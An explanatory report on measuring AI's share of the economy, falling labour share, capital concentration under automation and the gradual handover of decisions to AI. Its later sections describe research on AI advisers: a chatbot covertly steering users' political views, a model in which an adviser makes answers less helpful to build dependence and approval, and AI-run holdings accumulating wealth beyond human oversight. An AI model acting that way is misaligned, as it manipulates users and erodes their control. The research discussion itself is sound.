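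The price of AI itself is falling in a similar way. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. They adjust for quality by tracking what developers charge for a fixed level of performance and how fast algorithms improve. If spending grew 2.4-fold and output 21-fold, the price of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly 90% a year. Their shorter paper, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), treats the AI sector as a single economy and puts its "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US GDP, which was about $30 trillion.

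Semiconductors followed the same path for decades, as a passage that Conversable Economist (2026) quotes points out, and their share of GDP stayed modest.

A 21-fold increase in quality-adjusted output does not mean that AI became 21 times as useful. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles about every 18 months. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell offered a pessimistic version, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people keep running out of good uses for it. Patel replied that AI may have broken this pattern. Renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more now than three years ago, although the world has better chips and far more of them. More capable AI makes each chip more valuable to its users. If that continues, AI's recorded share of the economy could grow quickly even as each task gets cheaper.

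Korinek and McKelvey recommend that statistical agencies start building satellite accounts for AI. These are separate tables that regroup figures from the main accounts around one subject. Many countries already have them for tourism.

### Investment and revenue

Investment figures are easier to find, but they measure spending on AI rather than production by AI. A half-built data centre adds to GDP even though no AI system has run in it yet. Soto and colleagues describe several partial measures for the United States. The capital spending of the largest technology companies includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and it leaves out data centres they lease. Census figures on data centre construction cover the buildings but not the servers inside, which are worth more. Figures on computer equipment include ordinary office computers as well as servers.

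When a US company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but the accounts subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Soto and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. They found that these categories contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net effect varied a lot between quarters because sharp rises in imports cancelled out much of the investment.

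Revenue is a closer measure of production, because customers are paying for something AI has done. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Such rates can't last long unless AI takes over much of the economy. At 8-fold annual growth, companies with combined revenue equal to 0.1% of GDP would pass 50% within three years.

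Revenue also misses any gap between the price of AI's work and its value, as in the example of the $100 task. Todd expects prices are more likely to be below the value of the work than above it, because free and cheap open models force AI companies to compete. But revenue can also overstate AI's own contribution, since an AI company's sales pay for its engineers, electricity and the construction workers who built its data centres.

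### The US labour share

The official statistic people most often connect with AI is the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947 and just below the low set the previous quarter. Another official measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all US income, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers.

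Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay after inflation rose by only 0.7%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. We would expect figures like these if many firms had started doing $100 tasks for $1 and kept the difference, but also if firms with few competitors had raised their prices.

Productivity data are inconclusive about how much of the economy AI produces. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are unreliable, and the Bureau first estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 2.2% since 1947.

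In October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that AI is speeding up the fall in workers' share of income through investment, not by doing people's jobs. He wrote that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom, in an economy that had increasingly rewarded wealth over work for 25 years. Data centres now take money that would otherwise have built houses and factories, and they employ very few people for the capital they use, so demand for labour is lower than it would have been. Krugman expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

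This mechanism would work even if the data centres never produced anything useful, so a falling labour share could be a real effect of AI without indicating how much AI produces.

Other economists doubt that AI has affected the labour share at all. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, subtracts taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, from the value of output before calculating labour's share. When tariffs rise, they take up more of that value, so the unadjusted labour share can fall without any gain for the owners of capital. On the adjusted measure, the labour share of private nonfarm business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but Haver finds no AI-driven fall up to the first quarter of 2026.

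Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic doubt in the interview with Patel about whether the US labour share has fallen at all. Statisticians have changed their accounting rules several times in recent decades, and Imas mentioned research which finds no fall if the rules stay the same.

Most of the fall in the labour share in Haver Analytics' series happened before ChatGPT was available, which is the strongest evidence against AI being the main cause. AI may have contributed to the record lows of 2026, but the labour share alone cannot show by how much.

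### Can capital reproduce itself without labour?

Trammell has proposed a test that looks for the change that matters most in theory, which is that machines become able to make more machines without people. It uses a good's network-adjusted capital share, the part of each dollar spent on the good that ends up with the owners of capital at any point in the supply chain. The rest ends up with workers. The calculation is:

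n = c + (a₁ × n₁) + (a₂ × n₂) + …

n is the good's network-adjusted capital share, and c is the fraction of its price that goes directly to the owners of the firm that makes it. Each a is the fraction of the price spent on one input, and the n next to it is that input's network-adjusted capital share.

Suppose a factory without workers sells a circuit board for $100. Its owners keep $40 and pay $60 to suppliers of parts, power and maintenance, who pay two-thirds of that in wages. The board's network-adjusted capital share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 60%. The factory looks fully automated, but $40 of the $100 still goes to its suppliers' workers.

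If the share reached 100% for robots, chips and everything needed to make them, capital could reproduce itself. The economy could then grow as fast as machines could build more machines, however many workers there were. Trammell and Patel argue that this cannot have been true in the past, because each improvement in technology would then have permanently raised the growth rate, and the richest economies have grown at roughly steady rates for centuries. Forethought, a research organisation, describes an attempt to estimate how fast such an economy could grow if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate was that the economy would roughly double every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

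So far the data show no move in this direction. Trammell told Patel that the share for US computer and electronic products has been very stable at around 50%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, reports that the share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat and below its peak from earlier this century.

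These two series are among 12 indicators the Lab tracks for signs of an economic transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. It compares recent values with what random variation around 2010 levels would produce. The Lab finds strong evidence of transformation in two indicators, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and finds no decisive evidence overall.

The two strong indicators are capital's overall share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue trends much older than today's AI. The Lab counts a long trend as evidence if it simply continues after 2010, so a strong rating does not mean that anything changed when AI improved.

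Trammell's test can mislead because it tracks payments rather than physical work. A chipmaker that doubled its profit margin would raise the share it measures without replacing any workers. If a few technicians remained indispensable and could demand very high pay, the share would stay well below 100% even in an almost fully automated industry. Even if some goods reached 100%, the labour share of the whole economy would still depend on how much people spent on human-made things.

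### Capability, use and value

Many of the figures cited in arguments about AI's share of the economy measure what AI can do or how much people use it, rather than how much value it produces.

The clearest evidence of how well AI can do paid work comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

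This is a very fast improvement, but it does not mean that AI produces 41.3% of the value of freelance work. The index covers only projects that a client can describe once and hand over, which excludes many jobs. It also cannot show how many clients would choose the AI. A client who cannot tell in advance which 41 projects out of 100 will turn out well has to check all of them and find someone to redo the other 59. Soto and colleagues similarly distinguish what is technically feasible from what is worth paying for. Besides paying to run the AI, a firm has to connect it to its own systems, and no public data show how much that costs.

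Outsiders have studied AI's contribution to AI research more closely than its contribution to any other activity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

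METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed the method of analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

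METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of improvement has doubled from 1 to 2, then by the removal test, taking AI away would reduce it to about 1.2, a cut of roughly 40%. No other activity has a comparable outside estimate, but this one is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, and faster research does not by itself amount to a larger share of GDP.

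Data on use have different problems. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that say yes is rising and tends to be higher among large firms, but a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Soto and colleagues report that surveys measuring intensity suggest most use is shallow. AI companies know more about what their customers do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to job tasks and finds that use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis, but it covers only one company's products, and the conversations it counts may or may not produce anything valuable.

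Even detailed records of activity can mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR cautions that 8 times as much code does not mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes, assuming each line is as useful as before, that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree.

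Better data may come from employers. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Economics Institute, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share data on AI in their workplaces.

The 2026 evidence therefore shows that AI can do a large and fast-growing range of paid work. People use it heavily in software and a few other kinds of office work, and more widely but mostly shallowly elsewhere. The evidence does not show that AI produces a large share of the economy's value. Soto and colleagues describe the US economy in July 2026 as in a buildout phase, with booming investment but no broad displacement of workers. According to the newsletter Import AI, everyone working in AI finds it impossible to reconcile the technology's capabilities with the economy staying normal.

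One explanation for the gap is delay. Growiec and colleagues call AI's economic impact disappointing so far outside a few uses, but they point out that productivity often dips before it rises when firms adopt a new technology, because they first have to reorganise their work. Another possible explanation, based on the $100 task, is that AI may already be doing more than its price reflects.

If the cause is delay, productivity should start to grow faster in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. Soto and colleagues found that productivity does grow faster in exposed industries, but that the trends at each level of exposure have been fairly consistent over time. If the cause is falling prices, AI's sales could remain a small part of GDP even after it does most of the work. Showing how much people depend on AI would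 then require measuring what they would lose without it.

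## Who receives the income when human work earns little

If wages shrink to a small part of income, the rest goes to whoever owns the machines, chips, land and companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that without strong redistribution, such as a tax on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Within that group, most of it will go to those who save the most and invest for the very long run.

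### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Piketty's theory of inequality starts from the observations that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel accept both but point out that owning more capital does not always bring in more income. As long as machines need workers, each new machine lowers the return on the others and raises wages.

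Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a small group that owns every oasis in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops even though they sell more, and everyone else gets cheap water. In the same way, when the rich accumulated capital faster, much of the benefit went to workers.

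Full automation would end this correction. Machines that don't need workers stay useful as their number grows, so one owner's extra saving barely lowers other owners' returns. Wages may still rise, but they are too small a part of income to spread the gains widely.

### Who owns capital now

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person in a large population has everything. It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount per person. If a quarter of the population shared all wealth equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 0.75.

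Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* gives 0.77 for wealth in 2025. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise towards the wealth figure as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Some countries with fairly equal incomes would change even more than the United States, such as Sweden, where UBS puts the wealth Gini at 0.74.

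People hold very different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half the wealth of the poorest half is real estate, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst assets to own during automation. Most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither helps to make chips or robots. The land alone is usually worth little. The median US house costs $411,000, which could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

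Company shares should benefit much more, and far fewer people own them. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by US households. The next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the poorest half held 1%. These figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount. Ownership within the top 1% is very unequal, so Trammell and Patel conclude that the true coefficient is probably well over 0.9.

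Rising share prices have already widened the wealth gap. The shares and funds held by the richest 1% grew from $24.1 trillion at the end of 2024 to $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's FRED series *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that this group held 31.7% of US household wealth, its highest share since the Second World War. CBS News attributes much of the 2025 rise in share prices to investment in AI. But share prices partly reflect investors' expectations of future earnings, so these gains do not show that AI already produces that income.

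### How a gap in growth rates compounds

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no unexpected losses, inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with an income Gini of 0.95. It would keep rising only if some people persistently saved a larger fraction of their income or earned a higher return on their savings.

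A holding grows at its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return that its owner reinvests. If two owners both earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of it while the other reinvests 50%, their holdings grow at 18% and 10%. Let s be the first owner's starting share of total wealth, g the growth rate of that holding, and h the growth rate of everything else. After t years, the first owner's share is:

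s × (1+g)^t / (s × (1+g)^t + (1−s) × (1+h)^t)

Every year, the ratio between the two holdings is multiplied by (1+g)/(1+h). The two are equal when:

t = ln((1−s)/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+h))

If one owner starts with 10% of the wealth and grows it at 18% a year, while another starts with 90% and grows it at 10%, the first overtakes the second after about 31 years. The first owner holds 88% of the total after 60 years and more than 99% after 100. The second owner's wealth also keeps growing, and is about 20 times its starting level by the time the first owner overtakes.

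This result depends on both growth rates lasting. In an economy that needs workers, more capital would push down the return. If the return fell from 20% to 5% for both owners, their holdings would grow at 4.5% and 2.5%, and the faster-growing holdings would take about 114 years to overtake the others. The owner whose holdings grow more slowly could also save out of wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates households whose returns differ persistently. Wealth does not concentrate without limit in the simulation, and its Gini settles at about 0.63, because wage earners keep buying shares and new households with little wealth replace those that die. Full automation would remove most of the wages that fund those purchases.

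Past data show a much smaller gap in growth rates. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the wealthiest 0.001% of people owned almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and just over 6% in 2025. By the formula, their wealth grew about 1.4% a year faster than everyone else's. At that pace, they would need roughly another 190 years to own half of the world's wealth.

The richest 0.001% are not the same people each year, so even this gap doesn't show that the same fortunes keep outgrowing the rest. UBS finds a similar pattern among people with more than $5 million. Their combined wealth has grown by 6.1% a year after inflation since 2000, compared with 4% for ordinary millionaires. But UBS attributes growth in the brackets between $5 million and $100 million largely to more people entering them.

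### Why returns might keep differing

Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning higher returns than small ones even if everyone can consult the same AI adviser, because some investments are open only to large investors. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and big investors can own them. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. One reason for the increase is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that would lose value if the company explained it publicly.

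Private companies also create new fortunes, which dilute the old ones. A founder with a good idea and little money can still become richer than an heir. That would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by people who were already rich. But AI could also make private companies easier to value, or small savings cheaper to pool. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns but probably would not close it.

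Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Consider an investment that is equally likely to double or to lose 60% each year. Its average return is 20%, but someone who puts everything into it will typically lose a fifth of their wealth every two years, because doubling and then losing 60% leaves 80% of the original. Someone who invests a third of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash will typically see it grow by about 3% a year. The Kelly rule is to invest the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is a third. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

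### Inheritance and the end of catch-up growth

Today, most young people can build wealth by saving part of their wages. Without significant wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel note that heirs have often spent large fortunes until nothing was left. In an automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending too quickly, and slow-spending charitable foundations to receive a growing share of income. If people also lived much longer, the young might wait a very long time to inherit.

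Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because they had many workers and too little equipment. The formula Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a) shows why this shortage of equipment attracts investment. Suppose a is 0.4, and a poor country has the same technology as a rich one but a tenth of the capital per worker. A new machine there earns about four times as much as in the rich country, while income per worker is about 40% as high.

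Under full automation, a machine produces as much in a poor country as in a rich one. Investors then have no special reason to choose the poor country, so if its income per person starts at a tenth of the rich country's, it stays at a tenth. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would remain roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

A lot of progress depends on catch-up growth. UBS estimates that emerging markets' share of global wealth rose from 8.4% in 2000 to 28.8% in 2022, then slipped to 26.2% in 2025. UBS attributes the recent fall to growth slowing as these economies mature, so it is not evidence of automation.

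Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. But payments for the use of natural resources make up only about 5% of global income, so the poorest countries would receive a small share of that income even if they owned all the resources. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

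### Capital that no person benefits from

An AI system could also manage a holding that has no human beneficiary. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses AI-run corporations, or "A-corps", which would accumulate resources if they succeeded. A human owner would not normally want a company's assets to serve the AI's own goals, but might let an AI that performed well use some of them as it liked, as a kind of salary.

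Suppose such a holding starts at 1% of all wealth and grows at 20% a year, while everything else grows at 15%. By the same formula, it reaches half of all wealth after about 108 years. The AI's holding can grow faster even if people invest just as well. If both earn 20% a year, but people spend a quarter of their returns on living while the AI reinvests everything, people's holdings grow at 15% and the AI's at 20%.

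The time varies greatly with the assumptions:

| AI holding's starting share | AI holding's growth | Growth of everything else | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 15% | 162 |
| 1% | 16% | 15% | 531 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 935 |
| 1% | 15% | 15% | Never |

Starting with a smaller share only delays the result, but narrowing the gap in growth can delay it by centuries or prevent it. American law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A similar rule would remove almost the whole gap in the main example, although Trammell and Patel note that foundations can largely get around the American one.

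The example also assumes that nobody taxes, seizes or breaks up the AI holding for 108 years, and that investments paying 20% remain available throughout. Human wealth would grow more than three-million-fold in that time, so people would be far richer than today even as their share fell by half. Growth on that scale may be physically impossible, and if it stopped early, the AI holding might never become large.

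For the people of a single country, it makes no difference whether income goes to an AI holding or to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues show this by writing residents' income from capital, before tax, as:

(1−ζ) × r × K

Suppose the capital in a country earns 90, residents own two thirds of that capital, and they earn 10 in wages. Residents receive 70 in total, whether the other 30 goes to foreign shareholders or to autonomous AI. The two cases differ for the world as a whole, because foreign shareholders are also people and their 30 is still human income.

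Wossnig's simulation shows how ζ could grow. A country pays a foreign AI company licence fees worth about an eighth of its output, and foreigners use the accumulated income to buy shares in the country's companies. They eventually own about 70% of its capital. If the fees rise to a quarter of output or more as automation spreads, they end up with almost all of it. These are results of one model rather than forecasts, but the same process could transfer ownership to an AI system that kept its own earnings.

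Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which people and autonomous AI both accumulate capital, and AI's share of total income tends towards 100%. Inequality among people, as measured by the Gini coefficient for human incomes, might fall at the same time, because their part of the economy would grow slowly while the AI part boomed.

### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the starting point of Trammell and Patel's argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but points out that this share might stop rising at 70% or 80%, a possibility he thinks they skip over.

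Albrecht's main reason is depreciation. People supply more capital only if the return covers their impatience, which he puts at 3–5% a year, plus the value their machines lose. A machine might lose 5% of its value a year through wear. AI hardware also loses value because better hardware keeps appearing, and Albrecht considers total depreciation of 30% plausible. With impatience at 3%, each new machine would have to return more than 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, capital would stop growing relative to labour. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also raises the return investors need.

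This constraint is real but probably weaker than it looks from the 33% figure. If a chip costs $100 this year and an equally good one costs $75 next year, the first buyer needs enough rent to cover a $25 loss. But next year's buyer pays a quarter less for the same computing, so the rent needed for each unit of computing also falls. If progress stopped, chips would no longer become obsolete, and the required return would drop to about 8%. The estimate that a fully automated economy could double every year also implies returns well above 33%, at least until land, energy or minerals ran short.

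Albrecht also says that labour could become worthless if machines and people were perfect substitutes. But perfect substitution would leave the wage unchanged, so this case also depends on how far capital can accumulate.

Inequality could become extreme without the labour share reaching zero. Suppose capital receives 70% of income with a Gini of 0.75, wages receive 30% with a Gini of 0.4, and the same people are at the top of both. The Gini for total income would be about 0.65, slightly above the South African record. Ownership could also keep concentrating after total capital stopped growing, if patient people bought assets from impatient ones.

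The best case for a high labour share comes from goods that people value because a person made or performed them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how even a mild preference for these could matter. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human-made ones, and the consumer could live well on machine-made goods alone. But as machine-made goods become plentiful, the value of one more falls quickly. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect the value of one more unit, human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

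Trammell still expects the labour share to fall, because real machine-made goods are not all alike. People in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, inventors created cars and smartphones. AI could keep inventing things to buy, and the better these became, the less time people would want to spend on human performances. Other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce. Countries competing for military power may never stop buying more weapons.

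He concedes that human sport and chess might be exceptions. But a labour share of income below 5%, or one that went mostly to a few star performers, would do little to change who owned the economy.

### Will people keep the property?

Albrecht asks whether capital will take nearly all the income. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether people would still own the capital if it did. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but thinks the two leave their most doubtful assumptions unstated. These are that people will remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than theirs, and live under a legal system that respects private property indefinitely and at any scale.

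Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems can own property, the ones that seek the highest returns will end up with most of the capital, even if the law protects everything people own. He adds that AI systems without property rights will find it hard to trade and make contracts. He also points out that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to grow but do not discuss AI systems growing in the same way. The 108-year example supports his argument, since the AI gains its share without breaking any law.

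In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argued that people might lose their share much faster because rapid change creates new kinds of capital. Investors do not know which new assets matter, so they cannot spread their money evenly across all of them. AI systems would know more, and the human share could fall to roughly zero. If people missed the best investments and their holdings grew at only 5% a year, while the AI holding still grew at 20%, the AI's share would reach half after about 34 years instead of 108.

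Trammell and Patel presented their argument as what would follow if Piketty's model applied to an automated economy. Mowshowitz's objection does not refute that reasoning, but it matters a great deal if readers treat the conclusion as a forecast. The same compounding could favour patient families, foreign companies or autonomous AI, depending on who can own capital and keep it. Legal owners might not control what their capital does.

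### New bottlenecks and new owners

Even if people keep their property, today's rich may not own the assets that become most valuable. Automation could ruin the owners of office buildings while enriching the owners of chip factories, though both assets count as capital. Once labour is no longer scarce, income should shift to the owners of whatever limits production next, which might be chip production, electricity or rare earth minerals. The companies that develop AI might not benefit most either. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to the railways' engineers and owners.

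Chip factories and power stations are capital that the rich can buy, but to gain from a rise in their value, they have to buy before other investors see it coming. Suppose a power station earns $10 million a year and sells for $100 million. If investors learn that it will soon earn $50 million a year, its price immediately rises to about $500 million. Whoever owned it before the news gains $400 million, while a later buyer earns the same 10% a year as before.

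With new bottlenecks, other people could therefore replace many of today's richest without ownership becoming more equal. Labour was unusually hard to concentrate because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, everyone has exactly one brain, so nobody could accumulate most of the world's supply. No similar limit applies to how many chip factories or power stations one owner can hold.

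## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

People can keep their property and income while AI systems decide how both are used. An organisation can hand over such decisions without ever choosing to, through a series of small changes that each save time or money.

A company that makes commercial refrigerators might spend $100 million a year on parts, in 10,000 orders. If its three buyers each work 1,700 hours a year, they have about 30 minutes for each order. The company could delegate their work to an AI system in five stages. First, the system advises the buyers. Second, it drafts orders for them to approve. Third, they gradually come to approve almost everything it drafts. Fourth, it places orders itself within limits. Fifth, it determines which options the managers consider. A company can stop at any stage, skip one or go back. The buyers may still decide how to spend all $100 million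 while the system only advises, but people may decide very little once it sets the options, even if the organisation chart has not changed.

### AI advises

A buyer asks an AI system which compressor supplier to use. The system can search every contract and delivery record in seconds, so buyers who ignore it work more slowly than those who consult it. The buyer still chooses, but how freely depends on how strongly the advice influences them and whether they know enough to disagree.

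AI systems can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

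The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A long, detailed comparison of suppliers could therefore sway a buyer even if parts of it were wrong. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect a buyer, because an order takes effect before the persuasion wears off.

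The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. In the study, 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for four weeks and were then randomly assigned to three groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever it fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

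Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert persuasion may have had no effect.

This is partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives AI companies a commercial reason not to try this.

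A purchasing assistant would have far more chances to influence a buyer, who asks for a recommendation with every order. But the buyer can also check its advice against prices and late deliveries, which is harder with arguments about basic income. Neither experiment tested advice at work, so neither shows how far a biased assistant could steer a company's spending.

### How reliance can grow

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose influence changes with use. Let ε be the fraction of the time that a person does what the adviser recommends instead of what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice, it becomes:

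new ε = (1−δ) × ε + η × (1−ε)

Here η is how much the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser tries to win approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The less helpful answer earns less approval in that round, but in the model a dependent user questions the adviser less and rates it higher in every later round.

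In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in each later round. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the extra approval from the 14 later rounds is worth about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. One more round raises it to about 0.102, so the adviser gains by building dependence. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time.

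A safety test that examines one message at a time would miss this, since every message can be harmless on its own. Oberman finds that resetting the relationship often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build dependence. An outside cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the user has already followed.

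The model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and it assumes that reliance raises approval. Evidence on growing reliance is mixed. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks, before any covert persuasion. The covert persuasion did not clearly become more effective over time, but the chatbot was instructed to argue a point, not to build dependence.

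The refrigerator company could limit buyers' reliance on the AI by having them write down their own choice before they see the AI's, but this takes time, which the company hoped to save.

### AI drafts and a person approves

Once buyers follow most of the advice, it is quicker to let the AI write the orders. The company might then keep one buyer instead of three, who would have about 10 minutes for each order. Competitors that do the same can lower their prices, so going back to three buyers becomes expensive.

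The best evidence on how people treat AI drafts comes from private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or relative and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

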